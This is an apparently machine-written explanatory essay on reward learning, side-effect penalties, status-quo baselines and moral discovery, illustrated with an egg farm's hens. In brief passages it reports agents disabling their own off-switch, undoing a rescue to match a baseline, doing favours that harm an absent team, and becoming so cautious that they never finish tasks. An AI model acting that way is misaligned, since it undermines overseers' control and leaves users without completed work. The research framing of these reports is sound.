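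P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here φ̃ lists the feature totals that the robot produces when it follows w̃ in the training environment. Z(w) adjusts for how well other reward functions would have done there, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. If the training environment has no lava, the weight on lava has no effect on the formula, so the robot remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

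The robot then samples some weights from this distribution and picks the path whose worst score under those weights is highest. Averaging over the weights would discard the uncertainty.

In simulations, the robot avoided lava that an ordinary robot drove through, even when it had no lava feature and saw only 50 raw numbers for each square. Lava produced unusual numbers, and some of the sampled reward functions penalised them. The method worked much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because lava then received one of the familiar labels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward.

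For the egg company, raw barn recordings might correspond to the 50 numbers. A system designed around quiet barns would avoid barns that sounded strange, which could spare some distressed hens. It would also avoid a barn full of contented hens if they sounded unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own robot, which would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

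Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, since a reward only measures how much better one option is than another. Suppose the company's system has a feature for suffering but is unsure whether that feature's weight is 0 or −1. Compared with the cages, the aviary scores −2 if suffering doesn't matter and +2 if it does. Its worst score is −2, so the system keeps the cages. Compared with the aviary, the cages score +2 if suffering doesn't matter and −2 if it does, so the system keeps the aviary. The system's beliefs and decision rule are the same in both cases, so its choices differ only because of the starting point.

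### Penalising change

Other methods subtract a penalty for changing the world. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives

r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a baseline state and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty should stop a robot from breaking a vase to save a few steps, but still let it break eggs to make an omelette, which it cannot do any other way.

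To measure the distance d, they use reachability. R(x; y) is the agent's best chance of getting from state x to state y, discounted if getting there takes longer. Relative reachability is the average loss across all states z:

d(s; s′) = average of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0).

Suppose a farm site can hold cages, crowded cages, an aviary or nothing, and the company can normally switch between them. Without discounting, replacing an aviary with crowded cages carries no penalty, because the company can switch back. If planning law forbids rebuilding the aviary, one of the four states becomes unreachable and the penalty is β/4. With discounting, reversible changes can also carry a small penalty.

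Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead measure changes in what the agent could achieve if someone gave it a different goal. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a list of auxiliary reward functions. Qᵢ(s, a) is the long-run value the agent could obtain on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

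R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The auxiliary goals don't have to include the right one. An action that prevents many goals from being achieved, such as breaking expensive equipment, will probably also prevent the goal the designers should have written. Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in a test where an ordinary agent pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner. The full method, which plans several steps ahead, passed all five of their tests, while relative reachability passed three.

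The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent penalised only for losses disabled its own off-switch. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that this can also obstruct desirable change.

Neither penalty measures welfare. If the company's records are the same for calm and miserable barns, making the hens miserable leaves every recorded state as reachable as before and every auxiliary goal as attainable. Even with better records, a year of crowding may go unpenalized if the company can undo the crowding afterwards. The engineers could add a running total of suffering to the state, so that every extra unit made the lower totals unreachable, but they would already have to know that suffering was missing.

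Researchers now study side effects in language-model agents too, although *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that most of this work tests finished models instead of training them to avoid harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents did each other favours that could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for such damage reduced the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Like the hens, the absent team had no say, but the researchers knew what counted as harm to the team and could measure that harm.

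Too much caution can stop an agent from completing its task. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with λ above 1 never reached the goal. *RLVP* (2026) reports that training with a penalty and no reward for results reduced task success to zero in every run. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the strength of the penalty in response to observed losses, which works only for losses that somebody measures.

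### Reading preferences from the state of the world

Penalties treat every change of the same size alike, including changes that people want. Shah and colleagues try to infer which changes people care about. Their method takes the present state s₀ and considers every history that could have led to it:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history ending in s₀ | θ).

The weights θ describe what people value, and the method searches for the weights that make the present state most probable. It then adds those weights to the ones the designer specified.

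For example, an unbroken vase in the middle of a room suggests that the person who lives there has been walking around it. In a simulation, a robot learned to avoid the vase although its instructions didn't mention it. In another, the robot saw a basket of apples near some trees and inferred that it should pick more. It also learned that it could use up a battery to keep a toy train running. Agents penalized for causing change didn't do this unless their instructions rewarded it.

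Suppose an aviary on the farm has stood for three years, and each year its manager could have permanently converted it to cages for 2 extra units of profit. If he judges each choice by that year's reward and follows the Boltzmann rule, the fact that he kept the aviary multiplies the odds that he cares about suffering by about 400. But if he had instead kept cages through three chances to convert them to an aviary, the odds that he is indifferent to suffering would be multiplied by the same amount. Where most hens live in cages, the method will therefore mostly infer that managers are indifferent.

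The learner's inferences also depend on how long it assumes people have had to act. Shah and colleagues found that if the robot assumed someone had spent 100 steps collecting two apples, it inferred that she didn't much want apples. Similarly, a learner that assumes farmers have had a century to replace their cages will infer that they don't much want to, even if aviaries have only recently become affordable.

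The method can also miss things people do care about. When a vase stood far from the route its owner would have taken, she had never had an opportunity to break it, so the robot learned nothing about it and broke it. Making the robot unsure where she had started fixed this, because from some starting points she would have had to avoid the vase. A harder case is oxygen, which people need but didn't put in the atmosphere, so the method would not infer that they want it there.

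Shah and colleagues wrote the features by hand and gave the robot a complete model of how its world worked. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned components and reproduced skills of simulated robots from a single state. Learned features might capture a quantity that nobody listed, but only if people acted on it and the state reflects it.

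### Protection without measurement

One way to protect a quantity that no record mentions is to limit how far the agent's behaviour departs from a default. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, explain why this could be safer than trying to specify a good reward. They show that a reward function safe enough for a very capable agent to maximise must contain at least

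(1/p) × D(V†‖v)

bits of information about what people want. V† is the lowest acceptable value, and v is slightly above the value people could expect if the agent maximised an arbitrary reward. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins with those probabilities of heads, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome. If V† is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 2.3 million yes-or-no answers. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is unrealistic, although a version that allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes has the same form.

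Marklund and colleagues also study an agent that chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P‖P₀),

where P₀ is a default distribution chosen without knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences. They prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy and some small enough λ do better than the default, however little information the proxy contains. AI companies do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during further training.

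This kind of limit applies even to quantities that nobody has thought of or recorded. By Pinsker's inequality, if D is at most 0.02 (in natural logarithms), the average of any quantity can change by at most a tenth of its range. If suffering could be anywhere from 0 to 300 units a year and the default produces an average of 100, the agent keeps the average between 70 and 130. But a limit this tight also rules out large improvements.

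| Method | What it needs to protect something missing from the reward | Must people already have acted on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Data that look different when the quantity changes, and possible rewards that depend on those data | No |
| Relative reachability | Harm that makes recorded states harder or impossible to reach | No |
| Attainable utility preservation | Harm that changes what the agent could achieve on its auxiliary goals | No |
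| Preferences from the state of the world | A feature for the quantity, and past opportunities to damage it | Yes |
| Staying near a default policy | A default that treats the quantity acceptably | No |

### A reform and an expansion

Suppose the hens suffer 100 units a year and the system's reward doesn't depend on it. A reform would cut this suffering to 20 units, and an expansion would raise it to 300. Both would change the barns on record, so a strict penalty on change would block both.

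Let p be the chance that the system would carry out the reform if there were no penalty, and q the chance that it would carry out the expansion. Without the penalty, expected suffering is

100 − 80p + 200q.

With the penalty it is 100, so the penalty helps the hens unless the reform is more than 2.5 times as likely as the expansion.

| Chance of reform | Chance of expansion | Suffering without penalty | Suffering with penalty |
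|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 152 | 100 |
| 20% | 20% | 124 | 100 |
| 50% | 20% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 10% | 72 | 100 |

A system rewarded for eggs and money has an obvious reason to propose the expansion, but no reason to propose the reform unless the reform is profitable. For such a system, the first row is more realistic than the last, and the penalty is probably worth having. This is close to the model of neglected attributes, in which optimising a proxy drives down whatever the proxy omits. The odds may be different for people who have visited the barns, so a penalty that makes sense for the system could be a bad rule for the whole company.

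### Which status quo?

Whether the system stays out of the way of human reforms depends on its baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compare three.

The starting-state baseline is the world as the agent found it. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Because eating the sushi is irreversible, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline took it off the belt. If an egg company had already arranged to replace its cages permanently, a system with the same baseline might obstruct the builders.

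The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. The builders' work is part of this baseline, so the system has no reason to stop them. But in another test, agents earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, and many of them then put it back on the belt to break, as it would have without them. Similarly, a system might move hens out of a barn with a broken fan, collect its reward, and then return them.

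The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This removes the incentive to undo a rescue, and the baseline passed the sushi, vase and crate tests with either relative reachability or attainable utility. The baseline still relies on inaction being safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

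In the farm example, inaction means another 100 units of suffering a year and incurs no penalty. *RLVP* recommends penalising an agent only for what it does, never for what it fails to do. That is sensible for training an agent to complete tasks, but as a moral rule it would excuse the company from improving its cages. If the industry is already expanding, the rise to 300 units also counts as normal under the inaction baselines. The choice of baseline therefore determines which harms need a justification.

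The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect unjustified attachment to the present. If someone thinks it would be bad to move some quantity in one direction, and also bad to move it in the other, they should explain why the present level happens to be the best one nearby. The 100 units of suffering are a by-product of decisions about eggs and money, so there is no reason to expect that level to be the best.

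A defender of the penalty can answer that it doesn't depend on 100 being best. The system can't tell the reform from the expansion, and if the two are equally likely, change does more harm than good on average. Bostrom and Ord allow for this kind of reply, since risk and transition costs can both justify leaving things alone. But the reply justifies caution only until someone can measure the suffering and so tell the two plans apart.

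They also devised a double reversal test. Suppose contaminated feed is about to raise the hens' suffering by 80 units, and the company installs better bedding that lowers it by 80, keeping the total at 100. Later the feed becomes clean again, and suffering falls to 20. Hardly anyone would say that the company should tear out the bedding to restore the old level. If it should keep the bedding, then it has a strong reason to install the bedding even when the feed is clean. A system that recorded suffering and penalised every departure from its starting state would have a reason to tear out the bedding.

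### Blocking only what cannot be undone

A common compromise is to block only irreversible changes. Its main justification is option value, which is the benefit of being able to choose differently after learning more. Suppose that the company plans over 30 years, and that if it discovers the hens' suffering after five years, it will adopt the reform wherever it still can. Total suffering is then:

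| Decision now | Discovery after five years | No discovery |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Reform | 600 | 600 |
| Reversible expansion | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Irreversible expansion | 9,000 | 9,000 |

If discovery is certain, making the expansion irreversible adds 7,000 units of suffering. If the chance of discovery is 10%, it adds an expected 700. If nobody will ever discover the suffering, reversibility doesn't help the hens, because nobody will use it. One clear advantage of the rule over a strict penalty is that it permits the reform, as long as the company could go back to the old cages.

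Developers of language-model agents have started to classify actions in this way. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates actions that an agent can undo exactly from those it can only compensate for and those it can't repair at all, and shows that these differences limit how easily the agent can adapt to new instructions. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into five classes, and by default its software asks for permission before any action in the three riskiest classes. The paper presents reversibility as a supplement to judgments of severity, not a replacement, and notes that people may remember a public message after it is deleted.

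The company can likewise dismantle a crowded barn, but it can't undo the years hens have already spent there. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related point, that an agent can remain fully open to human correction without doing any net good. Some improvements are valuable because they are hard to reverse. A company might scrap its cage-making equipment so that later managers couldn't return to cages when egg prices fell, but a rule against irreversible change would forbid this.

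A broader defence of the status quo is that old practices may solve problems that nobody remembers. Suppose every barn has a gap under its doors that wastes heat. The system would seal the gaps to save heat, but they let out ammonia that would otherwise sicken the hens. Leaving them alone is wise even if no one can explain them. Farmers would have kept the gaps because sick hens lay fewer eggs, which cost them money. But if a hen's boredom in a cage costs them nothing, generations of farmers would have had no reason to correct it. Inherited practice is therefore a better guide to harms that eventually affect the people in charge than to harms that fall only on the animals.

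## How were missing moral considerations discovered in the past?

People have sometimes come to recognise harms that did not affect those in charge. Enslaved people described their own lives and fought for their freedom, doctors measured hormones in babies' blood, and biologists tested whether injured octopuses seek out a painkiller. People rarely discovered such harms by studying the choices of those in charge, which are the evidence a reward learner normally gets.

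### Slavery

Slaveholders knew that the people they enslaved suffered. They ordered the whippings, and their newspaper advertisements for runaways listed the scars. The moral argument was also available by 1688, when four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest asking whether anyone would want to be sold as a slave himself. But in the accounts of the trade, suffering mattered only as damage to property. In 1781 the crew of the British ship *Zong* threw more than 130 enslaved Africans overboard. The owners made an insurance claim for lost cargo, and a jury found in their favor. When the insurers asked for a new trial, the judge, Lord Mansfield, said the jury had seen the case as no different from throwing horses overboard, though he found this shocking.

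Most British people had never seen a slave ship and had heard about slavery mainly from those who profited from it. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom, alerted the campaigner Granville Sharp to the *Zong* case and in 1789 published a widely read account of his life. Another campaigner, Thomas Clarkson, interviewed sailors and collected shackles and thumbscrews to show to audiences.

Enslaved people also made slavery harder to maintain. In 1791 they revolted in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, and in 1804 its new leaders declared it the independent state of Haiti. Tens of thousands joined a revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831. The British Parliament, which had banned the slave trade in 1807, voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. It paid £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

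A reward learner trained on planters' decisions would have represented the revolts only as losses, which more guards could reduce as well as freedom could. To learn what the revolts were about, it would have needed to learn from the behaviour of enslaved people as well, using a model in which running away expresses a wish to be free. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright instead described running away as a disease, which he called drapetomania. A learner using his model would have treated the clearest evidence that enslaved people wanted freedom as noise.

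### Infant surgery

Newborn babies can't testify about their treatment or organise against it. As recently as the 1980s, surgeons often operated on them with very little anaesthesia. One such operation closes a blood vessel near the heart that should have shut after birth. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report that 77% of newborns having this operation received a muscle relaxant either alone or with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. The relaxant paralysed them, so they could not pull away or cry.

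Doctors knew that babies cry and flinch at things an adult would call painful, but many believed that newborns couldn't feel pain. The review *Fetal Pain* reports that many other clinicians who withheld pain relief cited the risks of opiates rather than any evidence that babies were insensitive. Nobody had shown what surgery without pain relief did to newborns.

In *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery*, Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green (1987) gave 16 premature babies nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant. Eight also received fentanyl, a strong opioid painkiller. In the other eight, stress hormones stayed high for up to 24 hours. The babies given fentanyl needed less help with breathing afterwards and had fewer circulatory and metabolic complications. In a second trial, of 36 newborns having other operations, the anaesthetic gas halothane also reduced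 the hormonal response.

These trials didn't prove that babies feel pain, since stress hormones can rise in someone who is unconscious, and 16 patients is a small sample. But fentanyl improved outcomes that surgeons already cared about, so even a doctor who doubted that newborns suffer had a reason to use it. Parents also pushed for change. Jill Lawson, whose premature son had surgery in 1985 with a paralysing drug and no anaesthetic, took his story to the press. In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised doctors not to withhold anaesthesia from babies solely because of their age.

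Even so, according to *New techniques, new challenges*, clinicians were slow to accept the message. It also notes that nobody can know exactly how an infant experiences pain, so doctors have to extrapolate from older patients who can describe the same procedures. Researchers made infants' pain easier to assess by developing scales that nurses could score. In the memoir *Personal perspectives*, a psychologist recalls taking a method for coding adults' facial expressions and adapting it for newborns. Many later pain scales included the facial movements that she and her supervisor identified.

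A learner trained on hospital charts from 1985, which repeatedly showed doctors giving newborns little pain relief, might have inferred that newborns' pain hardly mattered. More charts would have strengthened that inference. The trials produced evidence the charts lacked because researchers randomly assigned newborns to receive fentanyl or not and measured hormones that nobody had been recording. An AI system that could propose experiments might obtain such evidence too, if it had some reason to suspect that hormones were worth measuring.

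### Octopuses and crabs

In 2021 the British government introduced a bill on animal sentience that covered only vertebrates. The government had also asked a team led by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, to examine the evidence on cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and decapods (crabs, lobsters and shrimps). Biologists already knew that octopuses learn quickly, and British law had protected the common octopus in laboratories since 1993. Lawmakers lacked a standard for how much evidence of sentience is enough when an animal's nervous system is so unlike ours.

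Birch and his colleagues reviewed about 300 studies against eight criteria. Some criteria concerned anatomy, such as whether the animal has receptors for harmful stimuli and whether these connect to brain regions that combine information. Others concerned behaviour. In an experiment by the biologist Robyn Crook, octopuses injected with acid came to prefer a chamber in which she had given them a local anaesthetic, while uninjured octopuses did not. In another, by Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel, hermit crabs given small electric shocks more readily abandoned shells of a kind they liked less. A crab that puts up with shocks to keep a good shell is weighing the shocks against the shell's quality, which a simple reflex would not do.

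The reviewers had high or very high confidence that octopuses met seven of the criteria and that true crabs met five. They had much less evidence about some other species, mainly because few people had studied them. They recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods anyway, so that no animal would be excluded because scientists had neglected it. The government amended its bill, and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act became law in April 2022. Under the Act, a committee can report on whether ministers have given due regard to the welfare of sentient animals, and ministers must reply to Parliament, but the Act bans nothing.

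The review changed the estimated probability that these animals can feel, but did not settle how much their feelings should count. That was enough because ministers had already accepted that sentient animals matter. An AI designer could copy this arrangement by giving a reward function a feature for "suffering of sentient animals", with a list of such animals that reviewers can extend. Reviewers could then add crabs in response to new evidence, which would have no effect on a feature for "suffering of vertebrates". The quality of the list would depend on the reviewers' criteria.

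### Are we making a similar mistake now?

*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) argues that our society is probably committing some grave wrong without knowing it. Williams defines a moral catastrophe as wrongdoing that is serious, large in scale and widely shared, so that the people who do the worst of it are not the only ones to blame.

He begins with an inductive argument. Almost every past society committed great wrongs, and many of the people involved sincerely thought they were behaving well. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they owned slaves and crucified people. Like them, we know how much moral progress we have made but not how much remains, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to get everything right.

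His disjunctive argument is that a society can be wrong in many ways. It can be mistaken about who matters, what harms them, how severely to punish criminals or how much it owes to the poor. Suppose we are 95% confident on each of 15 such questions that our practice is not catastrophic. If the questions are independent, the chance that none of these practices is catastrophic is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. The stakes can be high even on cautious assumptions. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then killing 100 million pigs a year in the United States is as bad as killing a million people.

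The 46% chance of being right about everything depends heavily on the 15 judgments being independent. The chance rises to 95% if they all rest on one moral theory and would fail together, and falls to 25% if no two of them can be wrong at once. Williams thinks his figure is too generous to us, partly because some errors exclude each other. For example, we can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But a shared blind spot, such as a habit of ignoring anyone who cannot complain, would raise the chance.

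Williams sees limits to hedging against each possible moral error, for example by giving up meat in case animals matter. Money spent on one hedge can't be spent on another, on many questions either choice could be catastrophic, and nobody can hedge against a specific error they haven't thought of. Trying to affect the world as little as possible would neglect any duty to improve it, and would leave our children as ignorant as we are.

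Williams recommends that we prepare to find moral errors sooner and correct them quickly. Finding them takes factual research as well as philosophy. To stop killing dolphins in fishing nets, people may have to learn that dolphins are self-aware, discover which nets kill them, invent a better net, and inform the fishermen or the legislature. Correcting an error takes savings and flexible laws. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery, but too few states ratified it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have been wrong. He prefers sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to renew it. The egg company could apply the same rule to its planning system by having the reward function expire every two years unless people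 who had visited the barns renewed it.

Williams would accept sacrifices on the scale of a war to speed up moral progress, possibly including less privacy and plainer lives. He concedes that such measures might turn out to be wrongs that later generations have to reverse.

### Discovery or drift?

A sceptic can doubt that the historical record contains discoveries at all. If moral opinion simply drifted, each generation would still find its ancestors guilty by its own standards and call the change progress, so the record behind the inductive argument would look much the same. This objection offers little reassurance to anyone who assumes, as Williams does, that there are moral truths people can be wrong about, because if earlier societies were right where they disagreed with us, then we are wrong.

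The objection is weaker where people learned new facts. A baby's breathing after surgery doesn't depend on anyone's values, so the fentanyl trial would have informed doctors in any century. The objection applies more strongly to the Sentience Act, because someone who thinks animals don't matter can accept every finding about octopuses and still not consider the law progress.

Moral concern has also narrowed at times. Many societies once recognised strong duties to dead ancestors, duties that people in rich countries now mostly ignore. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904, after the state rewrote its voting rules. A reward learner that tracked white officials' attitudes through those years would have learned to exclude people whom the law had recently included.

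Explanations of moral change differ on how much reasoning contributes to it. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that concern for others began with kin and partners in cooperation, and that reasoning then extended it. People who have to justify their conduct to a group must offer reasons that others can accept, and they then have trouble explaining why those reasons don't apply to outsiders. Singer compares starting to reason in this way to stepping onto an escalator without knowing where it ends.

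Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), think that this leaves out the conditions under which people listen. On their account, people can develop either an inclusive or an exclusive morality, depending on their surroundings. Disease, scarcity and threats from outsiders favour exclusion, while security and prosperity make it easier to include strangers. Concern for strangers can therefore shrink again when conditions worsen, or when propagandists persuade people that conditions have worsened.

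Singer's account fits the Sentience Act well, since ministers extended a principle they already held. It explains less well why the Germantown protest, whose argument was sound in 1688, had so little effect for a century. Buchanan and Powell's account can explain more of the delay, but neither account gives much weight to force, such as the revolt in Saint-Domingue, which did not depend on slave owners feeling secure. Historians also dispute the role of money. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abandoned slavery once its Caribbean colonies had lost their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still thriving when Parliament banned it.

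These explanations suggest different designs. If people discovered missing considerations mainly through reasoning, a system might extend their principles to cases they have ignored. If security matters more, designers should be careful about when they collect data. Egg farmers surveyed during a price collapse may show less concern for hens than they would in a good year, and a system that keeps updating on their choices will learn to give hens less weight.

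### Training models on past values

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to teach language models how values change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, then further trained two sizes of the language model Llama 3 on each century's text. This gave them 18 models to stand in for people of the past. They scored each model's values on 19 dimensions, using its answers to questions about moral dilemmas and world views.

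In the first of three tasks, an AI system has to keep up with values as they change from century to century, and in the second it has to anticipate later values. In the third, the simulated people also learn from the AI, and the score depends on how close their values come to those of later centuries. Qiu and colleagues compared systems retrained on each century's preferences with systems trained on a projection of the trend. They used two training methods, RLHF and DPO, which learns from the same comparisons without a separate reward model. The table gives the best score for each kind of system on each task. Higher scores are better, but they can only be compared within a task.

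| Task and training method | Current preferences | Projected preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Keep up, RLHF | 4.28 | 6.75 |
| Keep up, DPO | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| Anticipate, RLHF | 23.25 | 29.49 |
| Anticipate, DPO | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| Influence each other, RLHF | 38.65 | Failed |
| Influence each other, DPO | 36.65 | 38.96 |

Neither approach won consistently, and Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. The scoring also assumes that later values are better, which the sceptic disputes. A system does well in the second task by matching the values of later centuries, so if values had become worse, it would have scored well by predicting the decline.

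More fundamentally, projection cannot predict how views will change on a consideration that its questions omit. The method records which of two answers each century's model prefers as +1 or −1 and extends the sequence. If a preference moves from −1 in one century to +1 in the next, a straight line puts it at +3 in the century after that, meaning the system should hold it more strongly. If none of the questions concerns hens, for example, there is no sequence to extend. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trends are much easier to learn than new moral concepts, which they think have driven much of moral progress. They also suggest using AI for moral philosophy.

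Their stand-ins for past people were also weak. The models had been trained on modern text before the historical text, the collection was almost entirely in English, and the researchers found that the models captured historical values only to a limited extent. Others now train models from scratch on old text alone. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. Such models absorb the attitudes of their sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When prompted with a period phrase about "the Jewish question", one of them produced the stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A neutral prompt produced a birth notice instead, so the example shows that the model contains the prejudice but doesn't show how often it appears.

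A model of this kind may be more useful for changing people's views today than for recovering the views of the past. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, randomly assigned 240 people to talk to either talkie or a current model and then predict its moral judgments. Those who talked to talkie became less inclined than the other group to believe that people used to be more moral. The two models also differ in size and fluency, so the age of the training text may not fully explain the result. Yakura and colleagues also warn that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of the time believed. One reason is that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour, as *Chronologic* (2026) notes. Several American states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, so a model trained on the surviving text would learn from far more writing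 by slave owners than by the people they enslaved.

### Can AI hold beliefs in place?

An AI system that both learns from people and advises them may slow down the changes it is trying to track. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of users who each make noisy observations of some quantity and share their estimates with an AI, which combines them and reports back. Users treat its answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence, and the loop repeats.

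Let n be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group almost surely settles on a false value if

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

and almost surely reaches the truth otherwise. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the influence of an old observation by four. After ten trips it counts about a million times over, while new observations enter at their normal weight. If both weights are 0.05, the product is 0.25 and the echo dies away.

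The theorem concerns a quantity with a true value that everyone can observe, so it applies to moral beliefs only by analogy. The users in the model also never learn that the AI is repeating them, and nobody checks facts independently. In a simulation closer to moral debate, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of a small GPT model argue about topics such as population decline while consulting an authority that summarised the group's views. The copies converged near one extreme on all four topics. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the participants were copies of one model and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority.

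Researchers analysed 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT on a public website and measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were. Among concepts related to morality, politics or religion, variety fell over time for GPT-4 users but rose for GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They describe this as early evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. People can also write about fewer subjects without changing their minds about any of them.

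Two of the same researchers later helped to test whether models entrench their own opinions while reasoning. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Bayesian rule that your present belief should not predict the direction of your next change of mind. If you could foresee becoming more confident, you should be more confident already. The study measured how strongly a model's initial belief predicted its later shift, with zero as the ideal. The score was positive in 51 of 54 tests of step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.103 on contested questions of value and 0.037 on forecasting. At 0.103, a model that starts 40 percentage points more favourable to a claim than another tends to shift about 4 points further towards it in a single step.

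In forecasting, where He and colleagues could check the outcomes, stronger entrenchment was associated with less accurate predictions. This suggests that a positive score doesn't only mean that first answers are too hesitant. Telling the models to think critically barely reduced the average score. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Feedback doesn't always reduce variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites experiments in which AI-only groups lost diversity when they revised stories, while groups of people and AI kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. Developers can also reduce double counting directly. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained models to give less weight to reports that merely repeat earlier ones. In a loop where simulated people passed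 the AI's own claims back to it, and the models had information about where each report came from, this reduced three measures of error by 65–77% in one family of models and 79–91% in another. The egg company could keep that information by recording which orders followed its system's advice, and leave those orders out when it retrains.
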